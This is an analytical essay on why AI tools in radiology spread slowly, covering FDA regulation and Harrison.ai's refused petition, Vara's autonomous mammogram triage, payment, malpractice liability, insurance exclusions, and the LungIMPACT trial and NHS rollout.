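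The FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans for AI in December 2024. Of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, 30 had one. The plans are becoming more established. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of device announcements, lists a June order that classifies a type of imaging software and includes a change control plan in its definition. But a company can only use a plan for changes it can specify in advance, so it suits retraining for a new scanner better than adding fifty new diseases.

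The FDA's list of authorised AI devices, updated on 4 September 2026, had 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. The agency authorised 335 of them in 2025, compared with 226 in 2023. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the number in radiology at 1,230. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so some devices are missing. The list also does not record whether anybody uses the devices on it.

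### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, whose software is available to half of Australia's radiologists, petitioned the FDA to drop part of this process. If the FDA agreed, a manufacturer that already held a clearance for software that detects or diagnoses disease could launch more products of that kind without a new 510(k). The same would apply to triage software, which alerts radiologists to urgent scans, if the manufacturer already held a clearance for a triage product.

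Monitoring after sale would replace repeat review under the terms set out in the American College of Radiology's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2026), a comment letter to the FDA. Companies would have to track how their products performed and let hospitals export the results. They could sell only to sites that trained their staff on the device, and the main users would have to be able to read scans without it. Existing rules on quality systems and on each type of device would still apply.

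Harrison.ai makes the case for the change in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. It says that radiologists in Sydney or London can use tools that check a chest X-ray for a hundred or more findings, while its nine American clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. Other companies also cut down their products for the American market, according to AuntMinnie's summary of the petition, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Harrison.ai estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, which could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

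The 1% is the petitioner's figure, but it is compatible with the higher figures from surveys, which count users rather than scans. It is only weak evidence that the FDA is to blame, because 1,230 radiology devices are already legal to sell, and something other than clearance must explain much of their low use. Harrison.ai could answer that these devices are too narrow to be worth buying, since a radiologist has to look for everything on an X-ray and software that looks for one thing doesn't save much work. That is plausible, but British departments can buy the broader tools, and they told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI had not reduced their workload overall.

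Most of the 48 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, accepted that the problems were real but called the exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful". The American College of Radiology was less opposed and suggested conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. Its members worried that a rush of new products could overwhelm the agency's ability to catch bad ones. They also pointed out that people outside a company learn about its device mainly from the public 510(k) summary. Exempt products wouldn't have one, so hospitals would know less about what they were buying just as they became more responsible for checking it.

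The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency considered it both against the public interest and legally impossible. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, a clearance shows that one device met the standard, but the FDA saw no evidence that the company would do as well with its next device. A team that has built a good detector of broken ribs may not know how to assemble representative scans of brain bleeds or establish the right answer for each. The petition also included no way for the agency to evaluate each company's monitoring plan.

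Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software, so the FDA concludes that experience does not guarantee good testing. Harrison.ai argues from the same statistic that if everybody fails at first, the requirements themselves should be re-examined. The statistic can't settle the disagreement because, as Carey reports it, it covers only devices that the FDA went on to clear, leaving out any that the review kept off the market. It also doesn't show whether companies used the hold to fix a weak product or just to supply more paperwork.

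The FDA had a better argument against the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if software became less safe or effective. Radiologists often don't know the right answer when they read a scan. The FDA pointed out that it may take a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram. A missed cancer is even harder to notice, because nobody orders a biopsy. It took a research study, published three years after the release of Epic's first sepsis model, to measure how many patients the model missed.

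Premarket review doesn't solve this either, since it relies largely on tests with stored scans. The case for keeping it is that it can keep out software that never worked well, while monitoring can catch software that gets worse or fails at a particular hospital.

Harrison.ai now supports two proposals to change the evidence the FDA asks for. The first would let companies submit tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, which are expensive and often unlike real practice. The second would have the FDA accept more data from hospitals abroad. The American College of Radiology has some sympathy with the first, provided that the users can read scans without help. Foreign data seem worth having, particularly from hospitals that have run a product for years. Dropping reader studies is riskier, because few assistive products have any other evidence on how radiologists respond to the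 software's advice.

The refusal may not be final. On 16 September the FDA log listed a new Federal Register notice under the same title as the petition. In August the FDA (2026) had issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on monitoring after sale and other topics. In November it gave Harrison.ai's report-drafting software a "breakthrough" designation, which brings priority review but not permission to sell. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), draft reports cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever reached the market.

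### Software that reports mammograms alone

European regulators have meanwhile let AI take over part of a radiologist's job. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union, for what it calls autonomous triage. In organised breast screening, the software can now report a mammogram as clearly normal without a radiologist seeing it. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining scans. The certificate does not cover women who come to a doctor with symptoms.

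Letting software clear mammograms on its own would save radiologists work, since European programmes have two of them read each mammogram and about 97% turn out to be normal. But if the software clears a woman who has cancer, nobody will look at her scan until the next screening round.

Vara credits the certification to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets each site's operating point, the confidence level the software must reach before it calls a scan normal. It then watches for changes in the mammography machines, system faults and shifts in daily performance signals, and tracks how many cancers the site finds and how many women it recalls for further tests. If these signals leave defined limits, which Vara does not give in its announcement, the site goes back to having radiologists read every scan.

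A site that tracked only its cancer counts would be slow to notice that its software was missing cancers. Suppose it screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 6 cancers per 1,000. Over 33 months it should find about 400, give or take 20 by chance. If the software began to clear one in ten of those cancers as normal, the site would find about 360. That shortfall is twice the usual random variation, but it would take nearly three years to grow that large, and by then about 40 women with cancer would have been told their scans were normal.

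Pooling the counts would help if the same fault affected many sites. Catching a fault at one site depends largely on the faster signals. For example, the share of mammograms that the software classifies as normal might jump within days of a hospital installing a new scanner. That would be a good reason to bring the radiologists back, even before anyone knew whether the software had missed a cancer. But a fault that didn't change the daily signals could last much longer.

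The evidence behind the certificate also has a gap. Vara cites the German study PRAIM, but as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested assistive use, and radiologists still read the scans that the software had tagged as normal. The cancers they found among those scans give some idea of what the software would miss on its own, but the count could easily be too low. A radiologist who has just seen a "normal" tag may look less carefully, and some cancers that both the software and the radiologist miss are found only later. A trial that randomly assigned women to autonomous triage or ordinary double reading, then counted interval cancers, would be much better evidence.

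Vara's case does not show that Europe has accepted the bargain that the FDA refused, because Harrison.ai wanted monitoring to replace the review of new products, whereas Vara had to pass a review and has monitoring as well. A notified body, one of the independent organisations that assess devices under EU law, examined Vara's product first, though Vara hasn't said which one. Unlike Vara's request, Harrison.ai's petition was about assistive software, with a qualified person still reading every scan.

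European programmes may now use autonomous triage, but none has to, and some national guidelines forbid it. Vara itself does not expect programmes to switch immediately. The Next Web notes that guideline writers had no reason to write rules for such products until one existed. One now exists, but they may reasonably ask for the missing trial before they change their guidelines.

EU law on AI adds little pressure for now. The AI Act treats AI in medical devices of this kind as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. In its announcement, Vara presents this oversight as already required, but according to The Next Web, the EU has postponed these duties for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Vara has therefore built its monitoring almost two years before the Act could require it.

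### Who pays, and who saves

A tool that has passed every regulatory test can still lose money for the hospital that buys it. American doctors and hospitals bill insurers with numbered codes that the American Medical Association maintains. If a chest X-ray has a code but the software that checks it doesn't, the insurer pays the same for the X-ray with or without the software.

New products have difficulty getting a permanent billing code. According to the American College of Radiology, the conditions include FDA clearance where the law requires it, widespread use and strong published evidence. The requirement for widespread use is circular, because many hospitals won't use a product until someone pays for it. Even a product with a code may not be paid for, because each insurer decides what to cover. IntuitionLabs cites a mid-2024 trade report that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans,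 had assigned payment for only around 10 AI devices. The FDA's list had about 900 entries at the time.

Hospitals also have to check, and keep checking, that software works on their own scanners and patients. The American College of Radiology says that radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for this. A large teaching hospital may be able to absorb the cost, but a small practice is less able to detect a validation gap and has less financial reason to look for one, so it will probably have to trust the manufacturer.

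Software can still pay for itself by saving time, if the buyer is the one who benefits. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and pays $2 for the software to check each one, or $100,000 in all. If this saves a radiologist 30 seconds per X-ray, it saves about 417 hours a year. At the average American radiologist's pay of $520,000 and 2,000 working hours a year, that time is worth about $108,000. The hospital roughly breaks even, before the cost of installing and checking the software.

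But that is only true if the hospital employs the radiologists and can put the spare hours to use. Many American hospitals rely on an independent group of radiologists, who bill insurers separately for reading scans. The hospital would then pay $100,000, and the radiologists would get the 417 hours. They could read more scans in that time and keep the fees. The two sides could agree to share the cost, but both would have to believe the 30-second estimate, which the surveys of radiology departments do little to support.

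Better diagnosis can be even harder to turn into income. If the software finds a lung tumour early enough to avoid expensive treatment later, much of the saving goes to the patient's insurer, which may be a different company by then. The hospital might even lose revenue. But it earns fees from follow-up scans, even when the patient turns out to be healthy, so paying per scan can reward it for using software that raises too many false alarms.

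Medicare generally pays hospitals a fixed sum per inpatient stay, depending on the diagnosis. The hospital pays for software out of that sum, but it keeps the savings if the software helps it treat patients faster and send them home sooner. That makes tools for emergencies such as strokes easier to justify than tools that look for slow-growing disease. Medicare can also make temporary extra payments for some new technologies, and Harrison.ai says it has qualified for one. These payments help a hospital start using a product, but the hospital needs another reason to keep using it after they stop.

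The calculation is simpler for a public screening programme that pays for both readings of every mammogram. In a programme that screens 1,000,000 women a year, radiologists do 2,000,000 readings. If software like Vara's cleared half the scans on its own and two radiologists read each of the rest, radiologists would do 1,000,000 fewer readings. The programme would save money if it paid per reading, or radiologists' time if they were on salaries. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so clearing the same number of scans would save half as many readings.

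## Who pays when medical AI is wrong

In the United States, as long as a radiologist signs every mammogram report, the radiologist or their insurer usually pays for a missed cancer, even if software missed it too.

### How American law assigns fault

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured them as a result. The standard is roughly what a competent specialist in the same field would have done, and using software does not change it. Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology, quoted in Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025), says that the radiologist is liable because a licensed physician must approve the AI's findings. The radiologist's signature records that approval, which makes it hard to argue later that the diagnosis was the software's.

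A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and sometimes for that of independent radiologists whom it presents to patients as its own. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it fails to keep its software up to date.

Developers are harder to sue. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about injuries involving software, few of them about AI. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, but courts have hesitated to apply it to software because software is not a tangible object. Patients who get past that obstacle generally have to identify the flaw in the design, not just show that the software gave a wrong answer. With a neural network, even the developer may not know what caused the wrong answer.

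Developers can also defend themselves with the "learned intermediary" doctrine. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that a manufacturer who has adequately warned the doctor about a product's risks has no separate duty to warn the patient. But FDA clearance gives developers little protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a 510(k) clearance does not block patients' claims under state law, because clearance assesses whether a device is equivalent to an existing one, not whether it is safe. In 2008 it ruled that premarket approval generally does block them, but hardly any AI devices have gone through that process.

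Lawyers most often cite the case of Joshua Sampson, whose father had died of an inherited heart defect. In 2015, at age 29, Sampson had several heart tests at a clinic in Alabama. The clinic sent the measurements to a company called HeartWise, whose software reported his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself. Sampson died of a congenital heart condition about six weeks after the tests.

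The Alabama Supreme Court threw out the negligence claim against HeartWise in 2023, partly because the company's licence left final medical decisions to the clinic's doctors. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the ruling as an example of how a contract can protect a developer. The law firm also suggests that companies describe their tools as an adjunct to doctors' judgement. This advice gives companies a legal reason to keep their products assistive.

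But the ruling protects developers less than this suggests. According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the court let Sampson's widow pursue a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it described its programme to patients. A carefully worded licence may therefore not protect a company that promises too much in its brochure. The court also revived the negligence claims against the doctors, but only because the lower court had dismissed them without anyone properly arguing the point. It did not decide how closely a doctor must check software.

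### Following or rejecting the software

A radiologist can follow the software's advice or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist follows it | Correct diagnosis, so no injury to sue over | A missed disease, for which the radiologist is liable if a competent colleague would have seen it; or a false alarm, with needless tests |
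| Radiologist rejects it | A missed disease that the AI had flagged, which is the hardest case to defend; or needless tests on a patient the AI had cleared | Correct diagnosis, so no injury to sue over |

A radiologist who follows bad advice from the software can't rely on that alone as a defence, because the radiologist was supposed to check it. Rejecting good advice isn't automatically negligent either. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, which deals mainly with Britain, argues that this is true even if the software outperforms the average doctor, because the legal test is what a human could reasonably have understood and acted on. That could change as the tools spread. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once a tool is standard, a doctor who doesn't use it may be negligent.

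A needless scan usually harms a patient much less than a missed cancer, so a radiologist who fears a lawsuit is safest following up everything the software flags. This practice, known as defensive medicine, costs patients money and makes them anxious.

AI may also recommend an unusual treatment. Malpractice law tends to protect doctors who give standard care, so legal scholars feared that it would punish those who departed from standard care on AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. It included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while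 American courts use juries.

Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans on average rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The German doctors were more lenient overall but showed a similar pattern.

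Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be a barrier to using AI. That seems right for treatment advice, as far as questionnaire ratings can predict verdicts. In radiology, however, the software's advice is about what is on the scan, and jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting it.

### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. Their study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study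 finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

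With at most about 260 people per version, the drop from 56% to 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to 73% is much harder to explain by chance. So a radiologist who misses a bleed seems to gain little if the software missed it too, and to lose a lot if the software found it.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped radiologists whether or not the AI had agreed with them. Bernstein attributes this to people thinking of AI as magic and becoming more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the cases where the radiologist overruled the software, but it fits less well where both missed the bleed. If the software's all-clears are rarely wrong, its agreement is good evidence that the bleed was hard to see, so jurors may have sided with the radiologist because the software looked reliable.

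A second experiment by the same group changed only how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 mock jurors who read about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% ruled against a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Hospitals could start reading scans twice immediately, but this would use up time that the software was meant to save.

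All these participants read a short written case and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and has to agree on a verdict. Most malpractice cases also settle before a verdict. But lawyers consider what a jury might do when they settle, so the results could affect payments even if few such cases go to trial.

The experiments also cover only patients who turned out to be ill. If a tool raises twenty false alarms for every extra cancer it finds, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is nearly always right. Patients whose false alarms were dismissed have no reason to sue, but a defence lawyer would want the jury to hear about their cases.

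### Why insurers exclude autonomous software

Radiologists already face large claims for missed disease. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* covers a study of nearly 400,000 American malpractice payments, in which 71% of radiology cases involved diagnostic errors, compared with 28% in other specialties. Since 2010 the average radiology payment has been $344,197.

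Insurers can cover such sums because radiologists make their mistakes independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 practices, each with a 1% chance a year of an error that leads to a payment. It can expect to make about 10 payments a year, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 practices use the same software to read their scans, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that leads to one payment at every practice. The average is still 10 a year, but the insurer would make no payments in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 payments in the remaining year, costing about $344 million.

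Software errors, like hurricanes, can hit many customers at once. Insurers cover hurricanes, but they have long records to base their prices on. Nobody has a comparable record for autonomous software, so many malpractice insurers exclude it from coverage. Works in Progress quotes contract language under which "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". Cover applies only if a licensed physician has reviewed and authenticated the reading. One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that lets software sign its reports may therefore lose its insurance for those reports, even if the regulator allows them.

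Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye test IDx-DR, solved this problem by taking on the risk. It has a product liability policy and promises in its contract to reimburse a clinic for damages that result from a wrong classification. The clinic must have used the device as its FDA label prescribes, on adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy and with images of good quality. The promise is feasible because the device does one narrow job under conditions the company has tested. A company whose software looked for a hundred findings on any chest X-ray would be taking on a much less predictable risk.

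### One extra miss in 100,000

Suppose autonomous reading saves a hospital $5 a scan, and each missed cancer costs it $500,000. Over 100,000 scans it saves $500,000, so one extra miss cancels the saving. In general,

extra misses per scan at break-even = saving per scan / cost per miss.

At the real average payment of $344,197, the hospital would break even at about 1.5 extra misses per 100,000 scans.

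With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, 100,000 mammograms would include 600 cancers, and one extra miss would lower sensitivity by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even very large trials can't measure such a small difference. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, the best estimate was about 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, but the confidence interval allowed for up to 32 more. At $500,000 each, that is anything from a cost of $16 million to a gain of more than $10 million, which makes the $500,000 saved on reading look trivial. (MASAI tested assistive software, and not every interval cancer is a miss, so this is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.)

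The hospital itself would pay less, because many patients with a missed cancer never sue. If one miss in ten led to a payment, the hospital would break even at ten extra misses, and the other nine patients would bear the cost themselves.

### Moving the cost to developers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will make developers easier to sue. According to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, it extends liability to makers of software, including AI, and victims do not have to prove a specific defect in the algorithm. The change matters most for products like Vara's, because no radiologist has read the mammograms that the software clears. A missed cancer alone probably won't prove the software defective, since radiologists miss cancers too.

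*Beyond Automation* points out that how the directive works in practice will depend on each country's legislation, and that product defects and professional negligence are separate legal questions. A European radiologist who signs a bad report can still be liable for it.

In the United States, the American Medical Association is campaigning for a similar shift. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. It argues that much of how AI is built and deployed is outside doctors' control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticises the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who reimburses whom (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

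In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to shield doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how their products perform. Hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product would share responsibility for the harm. The association is a lobby group, and its members would benefit from these proposals.

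Hospitals can also try to shift the cost by contract. In 2024 Mello and Guha thought hospitals were well placed to do this because many developers were competing for their business. They suggested that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for misuse. The largest AI companies may be less accommodating. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents. Anderson also sees movement away from this standoff. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance.

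### Does liability block useful tools?

In comments on the White House's AI action plan, the American Medical Association wrote that worries about liability "create hesitation around adoption". The mock-juror results give radiologists some reason to hesitate, since missing a disease that an AI tool flagged leaves them worse off in court than missing it without a tool.

For assistive software, though, liability is probably a secondary obstacle. Radiologists were already liable for what they missed, and a tool that helps them miss less should reduce their overall legal exposure. Many departments use AI despite the legal uncertainty, and cost and technical integration also limit adoption. Fully shielding doctors from liability could also do harm, because they would have less reason to check the software's advice.

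Autonomous software is different because a hospital can't realistically use it without insurance. Some caution is justified, since a fault in software that reads scans on its own could go unmeasured for years, as the shortcomings of Epic's first sepsis model did.

But an insurer that excludes all autonomous software treats a good product the same as a bad one. Suppose radiologists would miss 130 cancers a year and software would miss 100. There would be 30 fewer injuries to pay for. The developer, which used to owe nothing, might now face 100 claims, but it could cover them by charging hospitals part of what they no longer spend on claims against radiologists. An insurer would first have to trust the figure of 100 enough to set a premium, and few developers have the trials or monitoring data to persuade one.

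## Why faster scan reading does not mean faster care

Suppose a hospital has software that reads chest X-rays accurately, and that regulators and insurers accept it. A patient whose X-ray shows a possible lung cancer still needs a CT scan, a clinic appointment and usually a biopsy before treatment can start, and there is a queue for each. A faster X-ray report gets the patient into the CT queue sooner but doesn't shorten the queue.

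### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT tested this at five NHS hospital trusts in England. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Software called qXR checked every X-ray, and on randomly chosen days it also alerted the radiology department to those that looked abnormal, so that staff could report them first.

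| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan (only those within 14 days) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Patients' cancers were also no less advanced at diagnosis when the software set the order.

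The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-day cut in the time to diagnosis, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The confidence interval runs from roughly eight days faster to seven days slower. The true effect is probably near the middle of that range, because the 13 hours saved on reporting are only about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Even eliminating the whole 47-hour wait for a report would save only about 4%.

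These percentages are only illustrative, because the medians come from different groups of patients. The reporting times cover about 87,000 X-rays, while the diagnosis times cover the 558 patients who had lung cancer, whose X-rays may have been reported faster or slower than average. Still, reporting would have to take up a much larger share of the wait for faster reporting alone to make much difference.

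The wait for a CT is a better target. In April 2025 the national median for a chest CT was 15 days, though that includes routine scans. Halving that wait would save more than a week, or about fourteen times what the software saved.

Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, blames "everything that happens next" after the report. In *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, an announcement by UCLH BRC, the London hospital group that ran the trial, he lists telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic appointment and the specialists' meeting about the case. NHS guidance says a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT within 72 hours, ideally on the same day. Only 477 patients in the whole trial had a CT within 72 hours, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

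### Scanning patients before they go home

An earlier trial, without AI, seemed to halve the time to lung cancer diagnosis by speeding up reporting, which is odd if reporting is such a small part of the wait. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) compared sessions at one London hospital in which a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left with sessions in which the report came later. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reports and 63 days without.

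But the later reports took a median of only one hour, which can't explain a difference of 31 days. The hospital also followed up differently in the two groups. It offered a same-day CT to every patient in the immediate group whose X-ray looked suspicious. Those who accepted skipped the CT queue, which probably explains most of the gain.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the trial included only 49 patients with lung cancer. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days with immediate reporting and at least 78 without, a much smaller difference than the one between the medians. Even so, the result is a good reason to test software that triggers a CT booking as soon as it flags an X-ray. Woznitza now recommends redesigning the pathway along these lines, with a person confirming each flag before the CT is booked.

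Some hospitals have reported faster care after installing AI, but they changed other things at the same time. In one Scottish evaluation, the average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after the hospital introduced AI and also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the care pathway. Nobody can tell how much of the seven-day reduction came from the software.

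LungIMPACT also does not show whether software helps by catching cancers that radiologists miss, because radiologists could see its findings on all the X-rays. In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both marked the X-ray as abnormal. Diagnosing some of those patients earlier could do far more good than saving everybody 13 hours.

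It would not be easy, though. The software and the report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and the abnormality the software marked may not have been the cancer. On review, the researchers knew of only a few cases in which the person reporting had definitely made a mistake. Following up many more of the software's flags would also send more people for CT scans, which are already in short supply.

### Installing software in 66 trusts

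While LungIMPACT was running, the NHS was already buying this kind of software on a large scale. In 2023 it launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to regional groups of hospitals, called imaging networks, to install AI for chest X-rays and CTs at 66 trusts. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed the programme through interviews, meetings and documents in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*.

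The networks were supposed to agree contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. The three that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Of the 66 trusts, 24 were using the software by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025.

Procurement caused some of the delay. Each network received between four and nine bids and needed a panel of doctors, technical staff and procurement specialists to compare them. Some panel members felt they knew too little about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing bidders then queried the decisions, and a few brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so each had to either appoint a lead trust or leave its trusts to sign their own.

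After that, the software had to work with each trust's systems for storing images and managing the reading queue. These systems differed even within a network, so engineers often had to repeat the work for each trust. Trusts also had their own forms for patient safety and data protection approval, and many would not accept another trust's paperwork. Some approval committees met infrequently. The people doing this work often had clinical jobs as well, and the programme had scheduled much of it for winter, when hospitals are busiest. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found it easier.

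Almost all of these problems would have arisen even with a perfectly accurate model, so the delay was an adoption gap if the software would have helped patients. But eight of the ten networks in the study had chosen software that prioritises urgent scans, the function that made no measurable difference to patients in LungIMPACT. The NHS may have lost much less from the delay than the missed deadlines suggest.

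The programme's rules also limited how much time the software could save. Staff had to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's, so the software could catch something they had missed but could not shorten their reading.

### Early results and the national rollout

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports mixed results from the second stage of the evaluation, which looked at trusts already using the software. The number of patients who went on to further tests rose at some trusts and fell at others, and nobody was sure why. Results were better at trusts without a serious shortage of CT capacity, as one would expect if CT queues were delaying patients at the others.

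Costs were lower than just before installation, but patients' health barely improved. One trust had to stop using its software when the supplier went bankrupt.

Many trusts also could not measure whether the software was helping. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that only eight of 11 networks had submitted data on their performance before installation, although this was a condition of receiving the money. Staff often had to link data from separate systems by hand. A trust that can't measure the software's effect won't notice a validation gap or be able to show a sceptical neighbouring trust that the software works.

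In June 2026 the government nevertheless announced £20 million to bring AI for chest X-rays to every English trust by 2029, up from about half. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) says that radiologists using the tools analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". These figures are not clearly comparable, because the first is an average and the second is for complex cases in an earlier period. The national median time to report a chest X-ray requested by a GP was already only two days in 2025.

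The department also expects the tools to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of a GP's referral. LungIMPACT, published less than three months earlier, gives little reason to think prioritisation will do this, and Woznitza and colleagues advise the NHS to leave that function out. The case for the rollout therefore depends on the software's other role, as what the department calls a "second pair of eyes". That may be worth £20 million, but NICE, which advises the NHS on what treatments and devices to use, has not found enough evidence to recommend any AI product for reading chest X-rays.

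Use of AI has nevertheless grown quickly at the trusts that have finished installing it. By July 2026, AI was supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). That is more than two million of the over seven million taken each year. Counting X-rays measures use much better than the surveys that count departments, but it doesn't show how often the software changed a report.

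The British government has drawn a similar lesson from its AI projects in other public services. The Government Digital Service's post *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) says that departments can run pilots successfully but then struggle with procurement, data and proving value early on. The service plans to back fewer, larger projects and to deal with these shared problems centrally. That should help with duplicated contracts and paperwork, but it will not shorten the queue for a CT scan.

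### How much of the job is reading scans

Even where reading scans is the slow step, it is only part of a radiologist's work. Works in Progress cites a study which found that radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, discussed results with other doctors, taught trainees and checked requests. If software halved the time they spent interpreting images, it would free 18% of their working time.

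A reader of the essay objected that this makes reading look less important than it is. The other 64% includes meals, as well as teaching and procedures, such as guiding instruments through the body using live images, which many radiologists don't do. Conversations with colleagues took up less than 18%.

This objection is fair. If we count only reading and those conversations, reading takes about two thirds of the time, and halving it would free a third. That is probably too high, because it leaves out supervising scans and checking requests. A radiologist who mainly reads scans would probably save between 18% and a third of their time. That would still be a big saving in a specialty with so many vacancies, so the 36% figure is a better argument against replacing radiologists than against helping them.

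### A separate tool for every finding

Few products come close to halving reading time, because most detect only one condition. About 60% of radiology models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these account for only a minority of American scans. A hospital that wants to cover more conditions has to buy more tools, and each one takes some of the radiologist's attention.

Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT processed by three tools. One writes its findings into the image archive, another puts a risk score in its own queue, and the third needs a separate login. Each defines "urgent" differently. The description comes from Lior Eshel, whose company sells software for combining such tools and benefits if the problem sounds bad, but the problem follows from how the products work.

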